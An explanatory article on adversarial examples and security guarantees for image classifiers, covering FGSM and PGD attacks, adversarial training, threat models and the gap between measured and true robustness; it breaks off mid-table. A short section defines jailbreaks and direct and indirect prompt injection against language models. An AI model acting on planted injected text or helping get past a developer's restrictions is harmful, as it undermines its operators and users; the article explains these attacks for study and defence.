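# Security guarantees against a class of adversaries, and how they differ from robustness to known attacks

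## Adversarial examples, attacks and defences

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Some claims of robustness are based on particular attacks that researchers ran against the model and that it withstood. A security guarantee against a class of adversaries is broader, because it covers every attack that fits a stated description of the attacker, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers developed much of the vocabulary for such claims while studying image classifiers and later applied it to language models.

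The problem is older than deep learning. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by altering spam e-mails in 2004, and that Lowd and Meek followed a year later. Interest grew sharply after researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every network and every image they tried, they could find a second image that looked almost identical to a person but that the network got wrong. They called such inputs adversarial examples. One of their figures shows photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had recognised but labelled as ostriches after hardly visible changes. The weakness remains after more than a decade of work on it, judging by the title of a February 2026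 paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of labels. If the input is a greyscale image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses, which can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neural network uses these numbers and its parameters θ to compute a probability for each label, then returns the label with the highest probability.

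The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the correct label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, and changes the parameters to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes an attack as the same kind of optimisation with the parameters held fixed, in which the attacker changes the input to raise the loss.

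A toy classifier for three-pixel images computes the score 2a − 3b + c − 1.1, where a, b and c are the brightnesses of the pixels. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), whose correct label is "cat", gets a score of 0.10, so the classifier is right by a small margin. If it turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, "cat" has probability 0.525 and the loss is 0.644. The gradient of the loss with respect to the three pixels is (−0.95, +1.43, −0.48), so darkening the first or third pixel, or brightening the second, raises the loss.

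### Measuring the size of a change

An adversarial example has to be close to the original, and "close" needs a definition. Write δ for the change, so that the altered image is x + δ. The two most common measures of its size are:

- the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel;
- the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change to each pixel, add the squares, and take the square root.

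The two measures can rank the same changes differently, even with three pixels.

| Change δ to the three pixels | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| (−0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| (0, 0, 0.06) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In a three-pixel image, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 may change all three pixels by 0.04 but may not change just one by 0.06. An ℓ2 limit of 0.06 allows the second change but not the first. The limit is called ε (epsilon), and the set of all changes within it is the perturbation set, S. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ in S, that the classifier gets wrong although it gets x right. Choosing the distance measure and ε is part of writing a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do.

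Attacks also differ in what counts as success. Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack, choosing a wrong label in advance and looking for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Much of the later work fixes ε first, then searches S for the change that raises the loss most.

### One step and many steps: FGSM and PGD

Szegedy and colleagues used a slow general-purpose optimiser for their search. A much cheaper method came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

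x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the toy example its signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.04 the attacked image is (0.46, 0.24, 0.76), its score is −0.14, and the classifier labels it "dog". The loss rises from 0.644 to 0.766.

The effect of a change depends heavily on its direction. Brightening all three pixels by 0.04, which has the same ℓ∞ size as the FGSM change, leaves the toy score unchanged because the effects cancel (2 − 3 + 1 = 0). With the FGSM change, every pixel shifts the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues expressed the total shift as εmn for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, where ε is the change to each input. This is 0.04 × 2 × 3 = 0.24 in the toy example, but it would be 80 for a 1,000-pixel image with the same average weight size and the same change per pixel.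 They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same mechanism to work on them.

Experiments show that chosen changes can harm a classifier much more than random ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Chosen changes with about one-sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that such changes can be found with little computation. One FGSM step with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read, made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the test set.

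FGSM is quick, but it is a rough way of finding the worst change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its purpose was speed and that it does not look for the smallest change that works. It also trusts the slopes at x to hold all the way out to the limit, and in a deep network they often do not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead and computes the gradient afresh after each one. For the ℓ∞ distance, the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is

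xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π stands for projection: if a step has left the perturbation set, go back to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ this amounts to clipping, so that any pixel more than ε away from its original value returns to the limit. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

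With α = 0.03 and ε = 0.04 as before, the first step in the toy example moves the image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.47, 0.23, 0.77), which is within the limit. The second step moves it to (0.44, 0.26, 0.74). Every pixel is now 0.06 from its starting value, so the projection moves the image back to (0.46, 0.24, 0.76). FGSM reached the same point in one step, and always will for this classifier, because the toy score is linear and its slopes have the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image moves, so the extra steps make the attack stronger.

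An attacker can also start PGD from many random points in S and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this on a large scale and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Training on attacked inputs

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs. Each training step runs an attack such as PGD against the current model to alter a batch of correctly labelled images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels. Because the attack runs again on each batch, the altered images are adapted to the model as it changes.

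Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered digits, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size, which had little effect, leaving the error rate at 86.2% with one sort of noise and 90.4% with another. So the gain came from training on the worst inputs the attack could find, and the choice of training attack matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues noted that slightly more sophisticated attacks still find points of high loss for networks trained only on FGSM.

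Other defences process the image before the classifier receives it, or try to detect altered inputs and reject them. Adversarial training has held up better than most, but it adds a lot of computation, because every training step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured that loss for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed set of four attacks. One RobustBench category uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The most robust model in that category classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% after the attacks. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of the unaltered images correctly. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel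 also compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. In that comparison, the average loss on unaltered images was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data set and the distance.

### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker with white-box access knows the parameters and everything else about the system. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but knows little or nothing else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as mainly a way to test a system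 against the worst case.

Hiding a model's parameters gives less protection than one might expect. If the model returns its confidence along with the label, an attacker can change the input slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in confidence. Other methods need only the label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting examples on the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks that shared no training images. In the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, images made by attacking the original, undefended network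 fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. This was slightly more often than the 17.9% for FGSM with direct access to the adversarially trained network, so the direct attack had evidently missed some adversarial examples.

### Attacks on language models

Attackers target language models by writing or planting text. Two terms cover most of these attacks, and their definitions here follow Vassilev and colleagues.

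A *jailbreak* is an input that lets a user get around the developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. It typically leads the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

*Prompt injection* exploits applications that combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer, in a single prompt. The user may type the untrusted text (direct injection), or an attacker may plant it in a web page or document that the model will later process (indirect injection).

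Neither has a natural ε comparable to "no pixel changes by more than 8/255", because text is discrete and one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### A question from 2018

By 2018, many published defences for image classifiers did well against the attacks in common use. An attack can fail because there are no adversarial examples to find or because it searches badly for them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treated it as an open question whether the defended models were free of adversarial examples or only robust to current attacks.

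## Surviving listed attacks and surviving every attack in a class

Robustness to current attacks and freedom from adversarial examples are claims with different logical forms, and they need different evidence.

The listed-attack claim concerns attacks A₁ to Aₖ that someone ran against a model f. For an input x with correct label y, let δ₁ be the change that A₁ produced, δ₂ the change that A₂ produced, and so on. The claim is that

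f(x + δ₁) = y, f(x + δ₂) = y, …, f(x + δₖ) = y.

Researchers usually report it as a percentage: accuracy on the test set stays high under each attack. The class claim contains no list. It is that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S,

where S is the perturbation set.

Anyone can confirm a listed-attack claim by repeating the k experiments. The class claim is about the changes to the image, however the attacker finds them. An attack may use gradients, queries or guesswork, but it produces some altered image x + δ. If δ is in S, the claim covers the attack, even if nobody has invented it yet.

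A single counterexample refutes the class claim, but failed attacks cannot prove it unless they cover all of S. That is impossible in practice even for small photographs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values, and with a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so there can be up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed images, a number with 3,780 digits.

The class claim does not imply the listed-attack claim either, because a listed attack may fall outside S. A network guaranteed to withstand every small brightness change can still fail when someone rotates the image, so the choice of S is part of the claim.

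In 2017, Mądry and colleagues distinguished the broad class of attacks they wanted to resist from "specific known attacks". One version of their abstract describes a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary", while the version published at a 2018 conference says "a well-defined class of adversaries". The conference wording is the accurate one, because the guarantee covers only perturbations in the allowed set S.

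### A linear classifier that passes two tests

A classifier that takes three pixels as input is small enough to check completely. Its score is 2a − b + 0.5c, where a, b and c are the pixel brightnesses, and a positive score means "cat". The input (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) is a cat and scores 0.8. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator tries two attacks. One shifts the brightness of the whole image. It lowers the score most by darkening all three pixels by 0.25, which reduces it by 0.25 × (2 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.375. The other changes a single pixel. It lowers the score most by darkening the first pixel, which reduces it by 0.5. The classifier still outputs "cat" both times, so the listed-attack claim is true.

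The claim about the whole class is false. As with the earlier toy classifier, the worst change moves every pixel against the sign of its weight, which here means darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, which is more than the margin of 0.8. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues give this rule for any linear model.

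| Change | Score at ε = 0.25 | Score at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Darken all pixels by ε | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| Darken the first pixel by ε | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Darken the first and third, brighten the second, by ε | −0.075 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.2 the worst case still scores 0.1, so the class claim is true, and the last row proves it because no other allowed change can lower the score further. (These figures ignore the rule that brightness must lie between 0 and 1. With the rule, the three attacked scores at ε = 0.25 are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.05, so the verdicts stay the same.)

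Random testing would probably have missed the failure at ε = 0.25 as well. Only about one in 1,780 allowed changes pushes the score below zero, so a thousand random tries have a 57% chance of hitting none of them.

Classifying an image correctly after nearly every allowed change is a much weaker property than classifying it correctly after every allowed change, and a network can have the weaker property for most images and the stronger one for almost none. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2025) trained networks for the weaker property because worst-case training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. One of these networks, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, classified 93.82% of unaltered test images correctly. For 88.55% of the test images, it also gave the right answer on at least 99% of randomly drawn changes. Its accuracy under the PGD attack was 0.71%.

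### The attacker moves second

The claim that a model survives every attack in a class assumes that the defender fixes the model first, and the attacker then studies it and picks the worst δ for that model and input. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explicitly assumes that the attacker knows all the model's parameters and can tailor the attack to them.

Reversing the order gives a claim that is much easier to satisfy. Suppose a defender must choose between two spam filters, one that catches message P but misses message Q, and one that catches Q but misses P. If the spammer has to commit to a message first, the defender installs the filter that catches it. If the defender has to commit first, the spammer sends the message that the installed filter misses. Each message has a filter that stops it, but neither filter stops both. If a missed message counts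 as a loss of 1, the defender loses 0 when moving second and 1 when moving first.

In general, the defender can never do worse by moving second:

max over δ of (min over θ of the loss) ≤ min over θ of (max over δ of the loss).

Here θ is whatever the defender chooses, such as a network's parameters. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits and the other responds. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) applies this idea to systems under attack and warns against finding the best defence separately for each region of possible attacks. That shortcut allows a different defence for each region, but the defender must commit to one defence before the attacker responds. The inequality can then be strict, which would make the shortcut's answer too optimistic.

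Testing against published attacks can let developers choose their defence after seeing the attacks, which is easier because they can adjust it until it withstands all of them. Once the defence is released, the order is reversed, and a real attacker can choose an attack knowing that the defence is already fixed.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the class claim and its order of play into one formula, a form of problem that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

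min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered image, measured against the original label y. Keeping y assumes that no change in S alters what the image really shows.
- The maximum over δ in S is the attacker's move. It comes after θ and x, so the attacker can choose a different change for every model and every image.
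- E is an average over D, the distribution from which the images and their labels come. It averages the worst losses, one for each image.
- The minimum over θ is the defender's move, which is training.

Attacking a fixed network means solving the inner maximisation, which FGSM and PGD do approximately. Adversarial training works on the outer minimisation, using the loss the attack reaches in place of the true maximum.

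The formula yields a guarantee because, as Robey writes, the largest loss over S is at most t exactly when the loss is at most t for every δ in S. With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) means that the model gives the correct label a probability above one half, so no other label can come first. If the worst loss at x is below 0.693, the class claim therefore holds at x. For the linear classifier, again with the logistic function, the worst loss is 0.644 at ε = 0.2, which is below this threshold, and 0.731 at ε = 0.25, which is above it.

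Since ρ(θ) is an average, a low value limits how many inputs can be vulnerable but does not identify them. If ρ(θ) is 0.07, at most about 10% of inputs can have a worst loss of 0.693 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.07. Only a value close to zero ensures that the model is robust on practically every input, and Mądry and colleagues call a model "perfectly robust" only in that case.

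A high worst loss does not prove that the model can be made to err. Robey shows that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy exactly can still overlook an adversarial example. For example, a model might have ten classes, and the attacker might choose between two allowed changes to the input. After change A, the correct label has probability 0.11, one wrong label has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the model is still right, though its loss is 2.21. After change B, the correct label has 0.49 and one wrong label has 0.51, so the model is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker looking for the highest loss picks A and reports failure. Robey proposes that the attacker instead maximise the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

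### True risk, surrogate risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues call the average worst-case loss the true adversarial risk. It is essentially ρ(θ), although their version allows only altered inputs that could occur in the data. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run some attack A and measure

ρ̂(θ, A) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ],

where A(θ, x, y) is the altered image that the attack produces. This is the surrogate risk, and it is the number that papers report. Obscurity is the difference:

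obscurity(θ, A) = ρ(θ) − ρ̂(θ, A).

The difference between the largest loss over all allowed images and the loss on the attack's image cannot be negative, because the attack's image is one of the allowed images. This holds for each input and therefore for the average.

The same argument applies to accuracy if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes risk an error rate. The true worst-case error rate is at least the error rate under A, so true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy measured under A. Any attack therefore gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, though the bound is loose if the attack is weak. For the linear classifier at ε = 0.25, the one-pixel attack reaches a cross-entropy loss of 0.554 and the true maximum is 0.731, so the obscurity is 0.177. With the 0-1 loss, the surrogate risk on that input is 0 and the true risk is 1, so the obscurity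 is 1, the largest possible value.

Running more attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can't provide a lower bound. The tutorial chapter gives a typical example, a digit classifier trained with PGD at ε = 0.1. Its error rate was 2.83% under the 20-step PGD attack used in training, 2.58% under FGSM, 2.86% under 40-step PGD, and 2.84% under each of two further variants. One of those variants was supposed to take smaller steps, but the printed code sets larger ones, which shows that a claim about listed attacks covers only the attacks as someone actually ran them. The runs establish that true robust accuracy on those test digits is at most 97.14%. The chapter notes that someone may later devise a better optimisation procedure, so establishing a minimum requires a proof covering all of S.

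More test data does not help with this problem. In ordinary machine learning, the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and it gets closer as the test set grows. But Uesato and colleagues point out that surrogate risk is biased downwards. A million test images would let an evaluator measure the model's performance against attack A very precisely, but would not reduce the gap between the surrogate risk and the true risk.

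The bias also differs from model to model, so measured accuracy can rank models in the wrong order. A model with a true robust accuracy of 40% and a measured one of 60% will rank above a model with a true robust accuracy of 50% and a measured one of 55%. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this concern especially for adversarial training, where the model has been trained on the attack's examples, so the attack is not an independent test.

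Obscurity cannot be computed directly, since its definition contains the true risk, but a stronger attack can reveal a minimum for it.

### A network trained to resist FGSM

Adversarial training has the same gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that the inner maximum can only be approximated, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. That bound can fall without reducing the loss itself, whereas pushing down an upper bound would force the loss down too.

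In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested each version with ε = 8/255.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

An evaluator who ran only FGSM would rank the FGSM-trained network far above the others, but under PGD it did worse than the network with no defence. The upper bound on its robust accuracy is 0.0%, so its true robust accuracy is zero to the precision of the table. The network's obscurity with respect to FGSM, which can rarely be known, is therefore 95.1 percentage points in terms of errors.

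In the FGSM column, the network was more accurate on attacked images (95.1%) than on unaltered ones (90.3%). An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. FGSM was evidently not finding the worst images. Mądry and colleagues explain that the network can overfit to the very restricted set of altered images that FGSM produces, an effect known as label leaking. They say this happens when ε is large. For smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds images near those PGD would find, and training on them is reasonable.

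The training loss on the FGSM images showed no sign of a problem, falling to 0.00557. If this had been the true worst-case loss, at most 0.8% of the training images could have had an adversarial example.

FGSM training is still attractive because it takes little compute, but researchers still run into the same failure, now called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network remained robust to FGSM throughout. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, the collapse took about 75 batches, and accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse.

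Pan also compared the network's weights with their running average, which stayed robust. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so training guided only by the loss has almost no signal to reverse the collapse. A weak multi-step attack also failed to expose the problem. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, when ten-step PGD was defeating the model.

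*SORA* (2026) reports that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse, and credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Wong and colleagues. Pan judges that the failure has reappeared in a new form after each fix. Pan monitors accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy drops too far. Combined with a modified training method, this avoided the collapse in every run and reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The PGD check is a stronger monitor than the one it replaces, but 50.45% is again an upper bound.

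### One input, a test set and future inputs

"For every δ in S" covers all changes in S, but the claim must also specify which inputs are being changed. The narrowest version concerns one input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines local robustness at x as the condition that every x₀ within distance ε of x receives the same label as x. This definition only compares the model's labels with each other, so a model can be locally robust at x while mislabelling x and all its neighbours. An accuracy figure must also require the label to be correct.

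A guarantee at one input does not extend to other inputs. The linear classifier is safe at (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) with ε = 0.2. If the first pixel is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the score is 0.6, and the worst change lowers it to −0.1.

No classifier that uses more than one label can be locally robust at every possible input, because inputs just on either side of a decision boundary get different labels. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses a more attainable definition, which requires robustness only at inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. Confidence is typically low near a boundary, so the definition leaves those inputs out.

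Most published figures are averages over a test set. A true robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 test images means that the class claim holds, with the correct label, for 600 of them and fails for 400. It does not mean that any given image has a 60% chance of surviving an attack. The average can also mislead when attackers choose the image, since someone who needs only one forged image accepted can easily find a vulnerable original if 400 in every 1,000 are vulnerable. Uesato and colleagues distinguish adversarial risk, which is an average over inputs, from worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that could occur. Adversarial risk is never higher than worst-case risk, and they treat it as a more tractable substitute.

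A claim about future inputs requires a statistical estimate. If the 1,000 images are a random sample from the same source as the future ones, and 600 are robust, the estimated long-run share of robust images is 60%, give or take about 3 percentage points. That margin remains even if each of the 600 is proven robust, and the calculation no longer applies if the source changes.

The sample must also consist of images not used in training, because robustness on the training set can greatly overstate robustness on new images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so most of its errors on the attacked ones were due to the attack.

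More training data may be the main way to improve robustness. In Prach and Lampert's (2024) experiments on data sets such as CIFAR-10, reported in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, the quantity of training data was the main factor in robust performance. They also constructed a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

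## How a threat model defines the class of attacks

A threat model defines the class of attackers that a guarantee covers. It specifies the perturbation set S and other details, such as what the attacker knows about the network. Two tests of the same network can use the same S and still support different claims if one assumes an attacker who knows the network's parameters and the other assumes an attacker who sees only its outputs.

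### The parts of a threat model

Most threat models describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted changes and budget.

| Part | A narrower class | A wider class |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cause one particular wrong label | Cause any wrong label |
| Knowledge | The purpose of the system | The design, the parameters and the training data |
| Access | See the label for each input sent | See labels, confidences and gradients |
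| Permitted changes | Brightness changes up to ε | Brightness changes up to ε, plus rotations |
| Budget | 100 queries | Unlimited queries and computation |

A guarantee against one class of attackers also covers any smaller class within it, but does not cover attackers outside the larger class. Moving from left to right in any row therefore strengthens the claim, and true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

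A system's robustness depends on the attacker's goal, even when the rest of the threat model stays the same. Suppose a building uses face recognition, and an attacker may slightly alter a photograph before the system processes it. Out of 1,000 test photographs, the attacker can alter 400 so that the system gives a wrong name, but only 10 so that it gives the manager's name. The system therefore resists 60% of attempts to avoid recognition and 99% of attempts to pass as the manager.

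Some classes overlap without either containing the other. An attacker who knows the parameters but has a perturbation limit of 4/255 can carry out some attacks that an attacker with a limit of 8/255 and no knowledge of the parameters cannot, and vice versa. Therefore, a guarantee against one of these attackers does not imply a guarantee against the other.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adds two details to the threat model: whether the attacker must start from a random input or can choose one, and whether the game repeats. For example, the operator of a spam filter can retrain it after each new wave of spam, so a temporary failure may be tolerable.

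### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key, a short piece of secret information that the users can easily replace. Cryptographers now assume as a general rule that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and replacing one is slow and expensive.

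For a classifier, the design includes the architecture, the training method and any input filter. A defence that works only while these are secret protects only against attackers who have not discovered them. That class of attackers is smaller than it appears, and it can shrink further without the defender noticing.

Results from Mądry and colleagues show how much this knowledge can help an attacker. They attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network directly and with images made on two substitute networks. One substitute had the same design and the same adversarial training, but different random starting parameters. The other had ordinary training, which an attacker who did not know about the defence might use. All the attacks in the table used seven steps of PGD with ε = 8/255.

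| Network used to make the attack | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 87.3% |
| Copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Separate copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| The defended network itself | 50.0% |

An attacker who knew the defence but not the parameters lowered accuracy by 23.1 percentage points, about three-fifths of the drop under direct attack. An evaluator who used only the undefended copy would instead conclude that the attack does almost no harm.

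White-box evaluation goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle because it also gives the attacker the parameters, which are the closest thing most classifiers have to a key. Parameters make a poor key because replacing them means training the network again, and the table shows that many attacks still work on a network with new parameters. A defence can have a better secret, such as fresh random numbers for every input, but the threat model must then state that the attacker cannot see them. White-box attacks remain the focus of rigorous evaluation, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

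### Choosing ε

If ε is too small, the claim is trivial. On the usual 256-level scale, a limit below 1/255 allows no change to a stored image, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Allowing even a one-level change can reduce accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 95.09% of unaltered images correctly, 57.86% under attack at ε = 1/255, and 8.94% at 2/255.

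If ε is too large, an allowed change can alter what the image really shows, and no classifier can satisfy the claim. For example, the three-pixel classifier with the score 2a − b + 0.5c correctly labels (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) a cat. Suppose that (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) is a dog, which the classifier also labels correctly. An attacker can reach the midpoint, (0.25, 0.25, 0.15), from either image by changing each pixel by at most 0.15. The classifier labels the midpoint a cat, so it fails on the dog when ε is 0.15 or more. Any other classifier would also fail on at least one of the two images, because it must give the midpoint a single label.

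Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by at least 0.5 (ε ≥ 0.5) can turn any image uniformly grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so the attacker can change the label of every image classified differently. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure came from testing with FGSM alone and cannot be the worst-case accuracy.

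In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give a rule for choosing a range of attack sizes. The range starts at the largest ε at which an adversarially trained model still classifies attacked images about as well as an ordinary model classifies unattacked ones. It ends at the smallest ε that either pushes the trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. They test several sizes within this range because a single size can mislead. One of their models seemed to resist an image-warping attack when the warping was slight, but tests with larger distortions showed that it had little resistance.

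Many papers adopt the customary limits. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for example, describes its limits as standard choices in robustness benchmarks. Using the same limits makes results comparable, but it is not evidence that a real attacker would stay within them.

Robustness can end abruptly at the limit set in the threat model. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD held up to that value and fell sharply just beyond it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a likely reason. The first layer of a network trained in the same way had learned thresholds that filter out pixel values up to about ε. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with value 0, so raising one to 0.29 has no effect on such a network, but raising it to 0.35 does.

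The fall is more gradual on CIFAR-10, but the training limit still matters. Hou and Liu trained the same type of network at several values of ε and tested each version against a 20-step PGD attack at every one of those values.

| Training ε | Unaltered | Test at 1/255 | Test at 2/255 | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
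| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

In nearly every column, the network whose training limit matches the test performs best. A larger ε gives a stronger claim but lowers accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered images, so a developer who picks the largest available ε may be giving up accuracy for protection that the system does not need.

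Hou and Liu's remedy is a network that takes ε as an extra input and adjusts to it. It reached 93.85% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.16% at ε = 8/255, but with different settings of the network, and a defender would not know a real attacker's ε in advance. Hou and Liu report that the network also transfers well when the setting does not match the attack. A guarantee would still have to specify one setting or a rule for choosing it.

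### Several kinds of change at once

A system that has to withstand several kinds of change needs a larger S that contains all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested whether adversarial training works with such a set. They limited changes to MNIST images to 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance, 2 in ℓ2 distance or 10 in ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. They trained some networks against one type of attack and others against all three, using either every attack on each image or only the one that raised the loss most.

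In the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if it survived every attack of every type.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
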